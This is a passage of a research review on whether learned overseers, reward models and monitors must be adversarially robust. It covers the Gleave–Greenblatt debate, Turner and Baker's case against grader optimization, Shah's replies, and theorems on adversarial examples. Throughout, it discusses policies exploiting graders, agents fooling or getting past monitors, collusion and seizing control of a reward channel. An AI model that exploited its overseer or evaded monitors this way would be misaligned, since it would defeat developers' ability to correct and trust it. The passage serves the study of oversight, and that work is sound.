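
### Gleave's concession and the rollback procedure

By the end of the second exchange, Gleave mostly agreed that for ordinary RLHF, where people keep labeling outputs they can judge, fragility is a problem of sample efficiency. He wrote that at worst the policy would bounce from one adversarial example to another, "useless, but probably not that dangerous", and that with enough human data and some tuning it would probably work fine. His worry about hidden components also no longer seemed central to him. He said he would still care about robust oversight even if developers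 restarted the policy from scratch each time they updated the reward model.

Earlier in the discussion, Gleave had proposed a version of the return to a checkpoint, described in the previous section, to avoid that worry. Developers would repeat each stage of training from the same checkpoint, each time with a reward model updated on people's labels for the last attempt. They would discard every attempt until people approved of one, which would become the next checkpoint. Gleave expected the procedure to need many more labels than ordinary RLHF, and suggested using the difference to estimate the size of the robustness tax. Developers would also do more training, four times as much if every stage took four attempts instead of one. Greenblatt asked how the procedure would improve safety, since he saw no important safety property at stake apart from sample efficiency.

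Some evidence suggests that restarting can work. Ye and Benton retrained a small story-writing model from scratch with graders from successive rounds of correction. A stronger language model served as the expert. With graders from the second and third rounds, the story-writing model did as well as one trained directly on the expert's scores. It did not do as well with the first-round grader, which was trained only on the starting policy's outputs.

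The procedure is only as reliable as the human approval that ends each stage. People will approve anything that fools them, and they can also miss exploits that are rare. If an exploit occurs in 1% of outputs, people who read 100 outputs have a 37% chance of seeing no example of it.

### Greenblatt's conditions

Greenblatt placed two limits on his claim early on. He agreed that RLHF requires people to be robust to the AI system, meaning it can't systematically fool them, and called this "a pretty different problem" from the robustness of the reward model. He also said he was assuming a low-stakes setting.

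The definition of low stakes in Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* shows why the argument depends on them. Stakes are low if developers care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain. Let ρ be the most harm a single decision can do, k the number of decisions made before the system can learn from one, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than ρk√T. The average loss per decision is then at most proportional to ρk/√T, which doubles if the delay k doubles but shrinks as more decisions are made. With a delay of 100 decisions, and leaving out a constant factor, this limit is a tenth of ρ after a million decisions and a hundredth after a hundred million.

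The formula doesn't require the overseer to be right about every output, but it does require a correct training objective. The standard proof covers only convex problems, where following the slope downhill can't get stuck short of the best solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, though Christiano offers informal reasons to expect a similar result. The guarantee is also useless when ρ is huge, because if one decision can destroy everything of value, the system may make that decision before anyone can retrain it.

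Greenblatt said that for high-stakes use, it would be enough to filter a policy's outputs with a reward model that never gave a very bad output a decent score. He thought training did not require such reliability, but he supported work towards it. He noted that this work might look quite different from current research on adversarial robustness, because developers who wanted an always-correct reward model would also have to worry about collusion and about a system seizing physical control of the reward channel.

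Christiano also warns that even if no single decision matters much, things can go badly wrong through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. This connects the two conditions, because retraining helps only if somebody can tell that the steps are bad.

### Counting the corrections

Greenblatt and Gleave now disagree largely about something researchers could measure, which is how many human corrections it takes to bring a policy to a given level of quality, and how that number grows with the difficulty of the task and the strength of the policy. An experiment would have to vary difficulty and strength separately. A stronger policy finds flaws faster, but developers can usually build the reward model from an equally strong network, which may learn more from each correction. If Greenblatt is right, the number should stay manageable, or even fall, as both models improve. If Gleave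 is right, it should rise steeply on tasks that go beyond what the models learned in pretraining. Needing 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 corrections at successive levels of difficulty would favour Greenblatt, while needing 10,000, 100,000 and a million would favour Gleave.

The count of corrections would be hard to trust on the tasks that matter most. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, the only known reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness is to train a policy against it and see how long exploitation takes to appear. People can judge when that happens, but their reviews are expensive and easily miss small failures. The count would leave out corrections for any exploits they miss, so the feedback loop would seem to cost least on the tasks people judge worst.

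## The view that agents should not be built to maximize a grader's score

Gleave and Greenblatt both assume that a policy will exploit a weak overseer, but they disagree about how much damage this would do. In 2022, before their exchange, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker asked why anyone would build an AI system with an incentive to exploit its overseer. They trusted overseers no more than Gleave did. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident that nobody will do so even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent. But he and Baker concluded that this dooms only one way of designing agents, not alignment as a whole.

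### Grader optimization

Turner and Baker attack a design with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. In Turner's usual example, the designers want as many diamonds as possible, so the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. The designers try to give the actor the single aim of finding plans that the grader scores highly. Turner and Baker call this grader optimization. Turner later clarified that the term applies only when the actor mainly or solely optimizes the grader's output. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

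A grader-optimizer makes diamonds only as long as no other plan scores higher, so it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. It can do this without tampering with the grader. Even if the grader were an abstract rule, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while, the grader-optimizer would look for plans that Einstein would overrate.

Turner and Baker do not object to using a grader's scores in training. If developers reward an agent whenever it touches a diamond, each reward strengthens the computations that led to the touch. The agent may come to care about diamonds without ever caring about rewards. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner (2022) compares the training signal to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves.

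### The two children

Turner and Baker illustrate the difference with a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first the "value-child" and the "evaluation-child" act alike. Then the evaluation-child notices that his mother, who has a crush on his gym teacher, gives slightly better ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher, so he puts a little less effort into work and a little more into being near the gym. Once he is far more intelligent, he searches his model of her for flaws and finds that she would rate him at 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, if he scribbled certain symbols on a blackboard and tilted his head 63 degrees to the left.

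The value-child can make terrible mistakes too. One critic suggested that he might read about neurosurgery and ask a friend to operate on him to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that this could happen. But the value-child would be trying to work harder and getting it wrong. He has no reason to search for plans that only look like hard work.

### The optimizer's curse

The argument relies on the optimizer's curse. When someone picks the option with the highest noisy score, the winning score tends to be too high, and the expected overestimate grows with the number of options.

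Suppose that n plans all have a true value of zero, and that each plan's score contains an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The highest score is then entirely error, and it averages 1.54 for 10 plans, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for 1,000,000. Best-of-n sampling also selects the highest-scoring option, so with sixteen equally good drafts and the same kind of error, the winning score would overstate the draft's value by 1.77 on average.

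The curse does no harm in this example because all the plans are equally good. It may do little harm even when plans differ in quality. If true quality also follows a standard normal distribution, independent of the error, then on average half of the highest score is quality and half is error. The highest-scoring of a million plans then has an average quality of 3.44, compared with 1.09 for the highest-scoring of ten, so the wider search is still worthwhile.

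Turner and Baker's argument therefore depends on some errors being far larger than a normal distribution would produce, like the 10 million in the parable. They expect such errors because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with plan length. Even if the grader were a group of people who thought about each plan for 5,000 years, some long sequence of actions would impair their judgment and make them report a huge number. An ordinary person choosing between three research projects faces only a mild form of the curse, since none of the three is likely to contain an error that large.

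The standard remedy is to mark down high scores, using a prior for how good plans usually are and an estimate of how noisy the scores are. In the example where quality varies, this means halving every score. But both can also be wrong, and a wide enough search will find plans that exploit the errors.

### Why only one design is doomed

Turner and Baker observe that grading seems no easier for simple goals than for complicated ones. Nobody knows how to write a grader for planting flowers or petting dogs that a superintelligent actor searching over all possible plans could not exploit. These goals should be much easier to grade if the complexity of human values were the main obstacle, so they infer that the difficulty comes from designing agents to maximize a grader's score. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner treats the repeated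 failures at robust grading as evidence that it is hard whatever the goal, and that the design is a bad one. He does not think they show whether shaping an agent's motives through training is hard or easy.

They reject several fixes. One is to make the grader smarter as the actor gets smarter. This assumes that judging a plan is easier than inventing one, which may not hold when the actor designs the plan to fool the grader. Another is for the actor to accept any plan that scores above a threshold instead of the highest-scoring one, but many bad plans might also pass. A third is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring plans in some starting distribution, but it needs a distribution that contains mostly good plans. Turner makes an exception for agents with only a few possible actions, where he expects adversarial plans to be a minor problem.

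### Motives that need not be robust

Turner (2022), in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, proposes an alternative that treats a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who values candy might reach for it on seeing it, plan a trip to get some when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. If they stopped salivating at the word, they would still value candy. No single influence has to give the right answer in every possible situation.

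The habits also aren't under the kind of pressure that a grader is, because they direct the search for plans and nothing inside the person searches for the input that would activate them most strongly. A person or an AI system that can think about its own thinking has a further reason to avoid such inputs. Turner imagines the value-child arriving at school, where his friends are discussing a video game. The child predicts that the conversation will distract him in mathematics, so he finds an excuse to leave. Similarly, an agent that values diamonds can predict that looking for ways to fool itself would yield fewer diamonds, and choose to study better methods of making them.

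Turner suggests producing such an agent by fine-tuning a pretrained model, rewarding it when it collects diamonds. He says this leaves open questions. His main evidence that it could work is that people acquired their values without anyone aligning them to a robust grader.

### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought the comparison was unfair. He argued that any highly capable system selects strongly among plans, and that the results will be bad if it selects for slightly the wrong thing. A grader-optimizer might trick its grader, while training under Turner's design might instil the wrong values. Shah asked why the mother wouldn't end up with an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

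Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. An agent with Shah's current values would do about as well as one with the values Shah would hold after ideal reflection, whereas a grader that greatly overrates even one plan can lead to disaster. Shah agreed about his own values but was concerned about a different error. In his example, an agent in training holds a picture of diamonds in front of the camera, and the developers reward it because they think the diamonds are real. The agent may come to value pictures of diamonds, and would then use all its intelligence to get them.

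Charles Foster, another participant, argued that both designs require developers to instil the motive they intended, but that grader optimization also requires a grader the agent can't exploit. Shah thought both requirements were hard to meet because it is hard to judge an agent's plans accurately. In his view, developers who can judge plans well enough to instil the right values already have a robust grader. He admitted that this argument was loose, since a solution that is 80% complete might be enough to instil values, while a grader-optimizer needs one that is more than 99% complete.

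That concession matters for learned overseers. A grader used only in training has to be right about what the agent does in training, which is close to what Greenblatt asks of a reward model, but a grader that a deployed agent tries to maximize has to be right about every plan the agent might think of, including after it becomes smarter. Shah doubted that this second requirement favours Turner's design, because an agent with good values could also ruin them while making itself smarter, much as people might if they could edit their own brains. A good grader would reject plans that improved the actor without improving the grader.

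Shah's argument about training is stronger. Training favoured policies that refused the question about yogurt, whether or not they wanted a high score or knew that a reward model existed. Following Turner's advice would remove the agent's own search for errors but not this selection, so developers would still need a reward signal accurate enough to instil the right values.

Shah and Turner also disagreed less about practice than it first appeared. Shah expected most systems in the near to medium term to pursue goals directly, even if developers trained them with debate or amplification, and Turner agreed that those methods would produce such agents. Shah still wanted better oversight, because it would help developers notice when an agent had acquired slightly wrong values. Turner feared that researchers would waste a lot of time trying to build graders that nobody could exploit.

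### Simple graders and hidden conflicts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suspected that Turner was really objecting to simple graders that nobody updates and that have to grade an enormous range of plans. A grader could instead compare each plan with a billion patterns and average the resulting grades. It would work about as well with a few patterns missing, just as a person can lose a habit and still love candy. Developers can also update graders, as in the online correction of reward models that Greenblatt relies on.

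Byrnes also argued that Turner's design hides the conflict without removing it. If an agent's idea of a diamond differs from its programmer's, the agent may find what it considers a brilliant new way to make diamonds and the programmer considers an exploited loophole. After the two talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing and added the narrower definition of grader optimization. It was still hard to say which designs counted as grader-optimizers. Turner had sketched a planner that considers five changes to a plan at a time and keeps one if it is predicted to yield more diamonds. Shah took this for an ordinary grader-optimizer. Turner disagreed but admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction.

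### Does an agent attack its own values?

In a discussion in *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust?* (2023), one participant put the objection in more mechanical terms by describing an agent that uses one network to suggest actions, another to predict their results and a third to rate the outcomes. The agent's planner searches for the actions with the highest rating, whatever the agent is supposed to value, so it also searches for the third network's mistakes. Another participant replied that the planner is a tool the agent uses, and that although it could search for loopholes in the agent's concept of a diamond, an agent trained to make diamonds has learned to think about geology instead.

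Training might teach an agent to look for flaws in its own values. The first participant imagined an agent that finds a new flaw every 100 training steps, while people take 50 steps to correct each one. The agent earns a high rating from every flaw before it is corrected. The correction changes the network that rates outcomes but may leave the habit of looking for flaws intact. The second participant replied that honest diamond-making would earn rewards more steadily and gradually replace the habit. Neither had experiments to settle the matter, and the answer probably depends on how often flaws turn up and how quickly people correct them.

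A commenter on *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* raises a problem that would appear later, as an agent matures. In the commenter's example, the value-child has to study alone on a tropical island, with a grandmother who bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. The habits that kept him working at school no longer help, so he has to make hard work an explicit goal and plan for it, which gives him something to maximize. The commenter expects a superintelligent system to combine all its loose motives into one such goal, which may differ badly from what its designers intended. The reply was that the child's existing motives would guide this process, and that few people who learn not to kill and to be good friends give up those values when they become more reflective. But people are weak evidence here, since none of them has become superintelligent.

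### Monitors

Turner's advice is less useful for monitors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* supports part of it, since Gleave thinks exploitation is less likely when the main system pursues a goal that is largely independent of the helper's output. An agent that values hard work has no reason to fool a monitor that looks for cheating. But developers use monitors partly in case the agent's values turn out wrong. An agent that wants pictures of diamonds instead of real ones has a reason to get past a monitor that blocks fakes, even if it doesn't care about the monitor's verdict for its own sake.

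A monitor also can't protect itself in the way Turner expects a reflective agent to. The value-child can walk away from a distracting conversation, but a monitor has to judge whatever text someone else chooses to send it. In *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust?*, the person who opened the discussion doubted that the safety of powerful systems has to withstand attack in general, but accepted that ChatGPT's safeguards must, because some of its roughly 100 million users at the time were deliberately trying to break them. A model with good values would refuse many of these users' requests, but the users can fool the model too, and the monitor has to catch the requests that get through.

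## Must an accurate overseer have errors close to ordinary inputs?

All three views assume that a determined search can find errors in a learned overseer. Gleave draws partly on theory, since his "robustness tax" starts from a proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Other theorems show that in high-dimensional spaces, even a tiny set of errors can lie close to almost every input. If either kind of theorem applied to overseers, high accuracy would not protect them. Both kinds concern small changes to ordinary inputs, but a policy can make large ones.

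### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) contains the proof behind the robustness tax. In its setup, a classifier has to guess a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier sees one reliable feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also sees d weak features, each equal to ηy plus independent standard normal noise, where η is small.

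With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the reliable feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, and a single weak feature only 51.2% of the time. But if a classifier averages all 10,000 weak features, most of the noise cancels. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely mostly on the weak features.

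The attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06 in this example. This is far too little to flip the reliable feature and small compared with the noise in each weak one. But if the attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, their average becomes −0.03y, and the averaging classifier is right only 0.13% of the time.

Under the theorem, any classifier for this problem with accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). The proof depends on how often the reliable feature and the weak features point to different labels.

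1. Without an attack, they conflict with probability 1 − p, and the weak features are right. Let e be the fraction of these conflicts in which the classifier wrongly follows the reliable feature, and let e′ be its error rate when the features agree. Its total error rate is (1 − p)e + pe′, which is at most δ.
2. The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. Conflicts now occur with probability p, and the reliable feature is right.
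3. The classifier cannot tell these conflicts from ordinary ones, so it still follows the reliable feature in a fraction e of them. When the features agree under attack, they agree on the wrong label, and the classifier is right only in the fraction e′ of cases where it goes against them all.
4. Its accuracy under attack is therefore pe + (1 − p)e′. Because p is at least one half, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the total error rate in step 1, which gives the bound.

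With p = 0.95, conflicts make up 5% of ordinary inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, conflicts make up 95% of inputs, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of all inputs. For a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit under attack is 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% with or without an attack, so the bound cannot be tightened.

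More data doesn't remove the conflict, because the conflict comes from the distribution itself. The training method does matter. For a simple linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives a robust accuracy below 1%, while training against the attack gives a robust accuracy of p. The accuracy lost by making a classifier robust also depends on p. If the reliable feature were right 99.9% of the time, a classifier could ignore the weak features and lose almost no accuracy.

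### Weak cues to quality

Imagine a reward model that scores medical answers. Its reliable cue, whether the advice agrees with a clinical guideline, matches the experts' verdict 95% of the time. Its weak cues are thousands of details such as sentence length, headings, hedges and word choice, each slightly correlated with answer quality. Training the model to predict people's comparisons favours using every cue that helps. A policy could then adjust each detail of a bad answer slightly until the answer scored well, with the bad advice still in it.

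The analogy is imperfect, partly because details of style are not independent. A writer who likes headings probably also likes lists. If the 10,000 details amounted to only 100 independent cues, each would need η = 0.3 to give the same accuracy, and the attacker would have to shift each by 0.6 standard deviations, ten times as far. Some weak cues are also part of what makes an answer good. A policy that explains a drug's risks more clearly has improved its answer, whereas the theorem assumes that the attack leaves the true label unchanged.

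Where the analogy holds, it also explains why extra overseers may add little protection. Tsipras and colleagues point out that any classifier trained on the same distribution learns to use the same weak features, so one attack works on all of them. This supports Gleave's warning against averaging the verdicts of several helpers. Developers could instead make the overseer ignore weak features, but in the numerical example this raises its error rate on ordinary inputs from 0.13% to 5%.

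### When classes stand apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the conflict is not inherent in real classification tasks. In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the noise has no upper limit, so members of the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together. If any two inputs from different classes are instead at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate. It is also robust to an attacker who moves an input by less than r, because the input is still nearer to its own class than to any other.

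The classifier scores each class by the input's distance to it, divided by r, and compares the scores. These scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, which means they change by at most 1/r per unit of change in the input. Wider gaps between classes allow a larger r, and therefore smoother scores.

Yang and colleagues measured the gaps in four sets of images. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The nearest-class argument requires a gap at least twice the size of the attack.

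| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest gap between classes, training images | Smallest gap, test image to training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets pass, once a few duplicates and very noisy images are removed from the last two. But proving that a good classifier exists doesn't provide a way to train it. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images but only 44% on new ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to current training methods, which fail to carry robustness over to new images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised their best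 result from 49% to 52%.

The measurements also come from tidy benchmarks with few ambiguous images, and a larger sample might contain closer pairs. A few close pairs would add little unavoidable error, according to a theorem in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) for tasks with two classes and a definite right answer for every input. The lowest robust error any classifier can achieve against changes of size ε equals the smallest share of inputs one would have to remove to leave the classes 2ε apart. If that share is 3%, the best possible classifier has a robust error of 3%.

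Good and bad outputs may well not be separated in this way. If distance means the number of edited characters, they often aren't. An answer that recommends 5 mg of a drug becomes dangerous with one extra zero, and replacing "<" with "<=" can create a security hole in a program. If most good outputs are one edit away from a bad one, the rule implies that no overseer can have high robust accuracy against single edits.

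However, low robust accuracy of this kind need not be a fault. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Nana Liu, 2026) distinguishes relevant changes, which alter the true class of an input, from irrelevant ones, which don't. Robust accuracy usually compares the verdict on the changed input with the original label. If an overseer correctly approves 5 mg and rejects 50 mg, this measure would count the rejection as a failure. For oversight, the verdict should be judged against the changed text.

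The dosage example is still a problem, because the overseer's verdict has to change sharply when someone adds a zero to the dose and hardly at all when someone changes a heading. Making the overseer smoother everywhere, which protects image classifiers, would make it worse at noticing the extra zero. Developers could instead measure the distance between two answers by their meaning, and good and bad answers might then be far apart. But measuring meaning would probably require another learned model, with errors of its own.

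### Small error sets on large spheres

Separation guarantees that a perfect classifier exists, but a trained one usually makes some errors. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked how far from ordinary inputs those errors can be. They trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from, using spheres in 500 dimensions with radii of 1 and 1.3. A simple rule that classifies points by whether they are more than 1.15 from the centre makes no mistakes and tolerates any change smaller than 0.15.

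Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and d(E) the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest point in E. Gilmer and colleagues prove that, in n dimensions,

d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. The O allows for a constant factor, which was close to 1 when they checked the formula by sampling. The bound depends only on how many errors a classifier makes, so it applies to any architecture and training method.

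A comparison with a globe helps explain the result. On a globe, a polar cap with 1% of the surface starts at a latitude of about 79 degrees, far from most places. In 500 dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, and a cap with 1% of the surface starts at about 6 degrees, so most points are only a short step from its edge. A 1977 theorem shows that, among all sets of a given size, a cap has the greatest average distance from the rest of the sphere. If a classifier's errors are scattered in patches instead, they are even closer on average.

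With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives an average distance of about 0.10. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, raises the distance only to about 0.21. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.4 apart.

The underlying property is called isoperimetry. In a distribution that has it, any smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs, so every set of moderate probability lies close to most points. Isoperimetry is also an assumption of the law of robustness, a theorem about how large a robust network must be.

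### Errors that 20 million samples missed

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from the spheres and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million new points. They then found errors by starting from a random point and following the gradient that made the network's answer worse, without leaving the sphere. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The errors were possible samples from the data, but they were too rare to show up in the random test.

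An overseer could judge millions of ordinary outputs correctly and still have an error close to nearly every one of them, so an audit that samples ordinary outputs could miss these errors. The result depended heavily on the number of dimensions. With fewer than 100, the same search found no errors, which makes them less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried a simpler network, better suited to the problem. It squares combinations of its inputs and adds them up, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. It classifies every point correctly if and only if 500 coefficients, one for each axis of the ellipsoid, all lie between 0.59 and 1. With an unlimited supply of training points, the network met this condition. With one million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients fell outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. (A caption in the same paper gives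 394 coefficients and 10⁻¹¹.) On a typical point the wrong coefficients balance out, but a search can move the point towards an axis with a wrong coefficient, where the others don't compensate for it.

Even an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ would allow an average distance to the nearest error of only about 0.41. The limit disappears if the network makes no errors at all, but ordinary training doesn't aim for that. When Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network from a perfect solution, its average loss kept falling during training, but after 1,000 steps they could find errors. Training had made the network more confident on typical points and worse on rare ones.

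A larger comparison covered 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. In the networks whose error rate could be estimated, the errors lay about as far from ordinary inputs as the theorem allows at that error rate. Rearranging the errors would therefore have added almost no distance, and only reducing their number could have moved them further away.

### From spheres to other spaces

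*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to any space with strong concentration of measure, where most of the probability lies close to every set containing at least half of it. The quantity α(b) is the largest share of the probability that can lie further than b from such a set. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

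To prove this, suppose that at least half of the inputs lay further than b from every error. By the definition of α(b), all but a share α(b) of the probability would lie within b of those inputs. The error set has probability greater than α(b), so part of it would lie within b of them, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of the inputs are therefore within b of an error, and by the same definition, all but a share α(c) of inputs are within b + c of one.

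Their examples include inputs made of n independent parts, where the attacker can replace whole parts. This is the closest of their cases to text. If the error set has probability μ, the share of inputs within b replacements of an error is at least

1 − e^(−b²/n) / μ

With 1,000 parts and an error rate of 1%, an attacker who makes the right 96 replacements can reach an error from 99% of inputs. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the number only to 136. If a 1,000-word answer were a series of independent words, changing the right tenth of them would nearly always be enough to fool an overseer with 99% accuracy. But the words in a real answer depend heavily on one another, so the formula can't give a number of edits for real text.

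*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound that covers even classifiers without errors, because it counts any small change that alters the verdict as an adversarial example, even when the change moves the input into another class. By this standard, an overseer that approves a correct dosage and correctly rejects the same dosage with an extra zero has an adversarial example.

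Their main result concerns inputs with n values between 0 and 1, such as the pixels of an image. They consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected a misprint in the formula. With the correction, a random member of the class is misclassified, or lies within ε of an input with a different verdict, with a probability of at least

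1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest value of the class's probability density, which is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole space. In that case, a change of size 2 is enough for more than 99.9999% of inputs. This is a small change for a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, since two such images can be up to 55 apart.

The guarantee depends heavily on U, however. If U is 10^100, the formula guarantees nothing for changes smaller than about 8.5. Confining each of the 3,072 values to 93% of its range is enough to give a class that density. Real images are much more restricted, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

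Shafahi and colleagues also showed that having many dimensions does not by itself make a task hard to defend. Enlarging the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels adds dimensions but leaves the fundamental limit on robustness per pixel unchanged. In their experiments, digits enlarged to 3,136 values were much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072. They attribute much of the difference to the greater variety of the photographs. If the same is true of text, an overseer for one narrow task may be easier to defend than one that judges everything a general assistant writes.

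### How tightly real data are packed

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that robustness requires tightly packed data. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ against changes of size ε, then at least one class must have 1 − δ of its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε). Packing is not sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same small region. But if the classes are packed into regions that are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues argue that natural images are probably packed this way, because people recognize them reliably despite small changes.

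They mention an exception that matters for monitors. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust to changes, and it is also accurate if the other class is rare. If one output in a thousand is dangerous, a monitor that passes everything is 99.9% accurate, and no change to a harmless output changes its answer, but it is useless because it never catches a dangerous output. Developers therefore need to measure a monitor's robustness on dangerous outputs separately.

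Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues have since tested the packing condition on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images. For each class, they estimated the volume of the smallest box that contains all its images and is aligned with the main directions of variation. For the seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the box for a typical class has a volume of about 10^−1,067, where the whole space has a volume of 1. At higher resolutions, the volumes shrank even faster than expected from the number of dimensions alone.

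The concentration bound is useless for data packed this tightly. For the typical seed class, it guarantees nothing unless the attacker is allowed to change each pixel by about half its full range, which would ruin the image. The exact volumes are doubtful, because the seed dataset has only 300 original photographs per class and the researchers produced the rest by flipping, cropping and filtering them. But the true volumes would have to be hundreds of orders of magnitude larger for the bound to be useful.

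Other evidence on images supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues cite two studies that calculated a lower limit on any classifier's robust error on standard datasets and found that it was zero at the usual attack sizes. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error set for MNIST that contained 1% of the images and lay 6.59 away from the rest on average. They also trained a network that got 0.7% of images wrong, and its errors were only 1.3 away. Trained networks' errors on the spheres were about as far away as geometry allows, but on real digits the errors were about five times closer than they had to be.

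The classifiers were not robust, even though the bound failed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks with various architectures and defences, at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this change shrank as resolution rose, by a factor of about six for the food photographs and more than twenty for the AI-generated images.

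The total change grew from about 2.0 to 5.2 for the food photographs because the larger images have 39 times as many values, but keeping the change per pixel constant would have required a sixfold increase. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the shape of the data or the architecture of neural networks. If it is the architecture, a different kind of overseer might avoid the problem.

### Packing and separation in text

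None of these measurements involve text, but a rough calculation suggests that plausible text is also concentrated in a tiny fraction of the possible outputs. If a policy typically has ten plausible choices for each token, only about one in 10^370 possible outputs of 100 tokens is plausible (10^100 out of 10^470). Concentration theorems that assume evenly spread data therefore don't show that an overseer for text must have errors near most ordinary outputs.

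Good and bad outputs are less well separated in text, at least when distance means the number of edits. A single edit can turn good advice into bad advice, so an overseer must draw its boundary in exactly the right place, very close to many ordinary outputs. If the boundary is slightly wrong, the overseer will have errors close to those outputs, and this has little to do with the number of dimensions. The theorems don't rule out drawing the boundary correctly, as people often can when they read carefully, but they also give no reason to expect that an overseer will learn to do so from a limited set of human comparisons.

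Researchers could test this directly by taking outputs that an overseer judges correctly and searching for the fewest edits that lead to a wrong verdict. People would have to judge each edited output again, since an edit can change the correct verdict as well as the overseer's. If two or three edits were usually enough, the overseer would be fragile whether or not any theorem required it. Even if it usually took dozens, developers would have to repeat the test on outputs from later in training, because optimization pressure may move the policy away from the outputs they had checked.

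## How much size, data and computation robustness needs

Even where a robust overseer is possible, developers may be unable to build it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why attackers can fool every known classifier. A robust classifier may not exist for the task, finding one may take too much data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right method yet. The theorems about errors close to ordinary inputs concern whether a robust classifier exists. Other theorems concern how much data and computation robustness needs, or how large the model must be, which is not on the list.

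### The law of robustness

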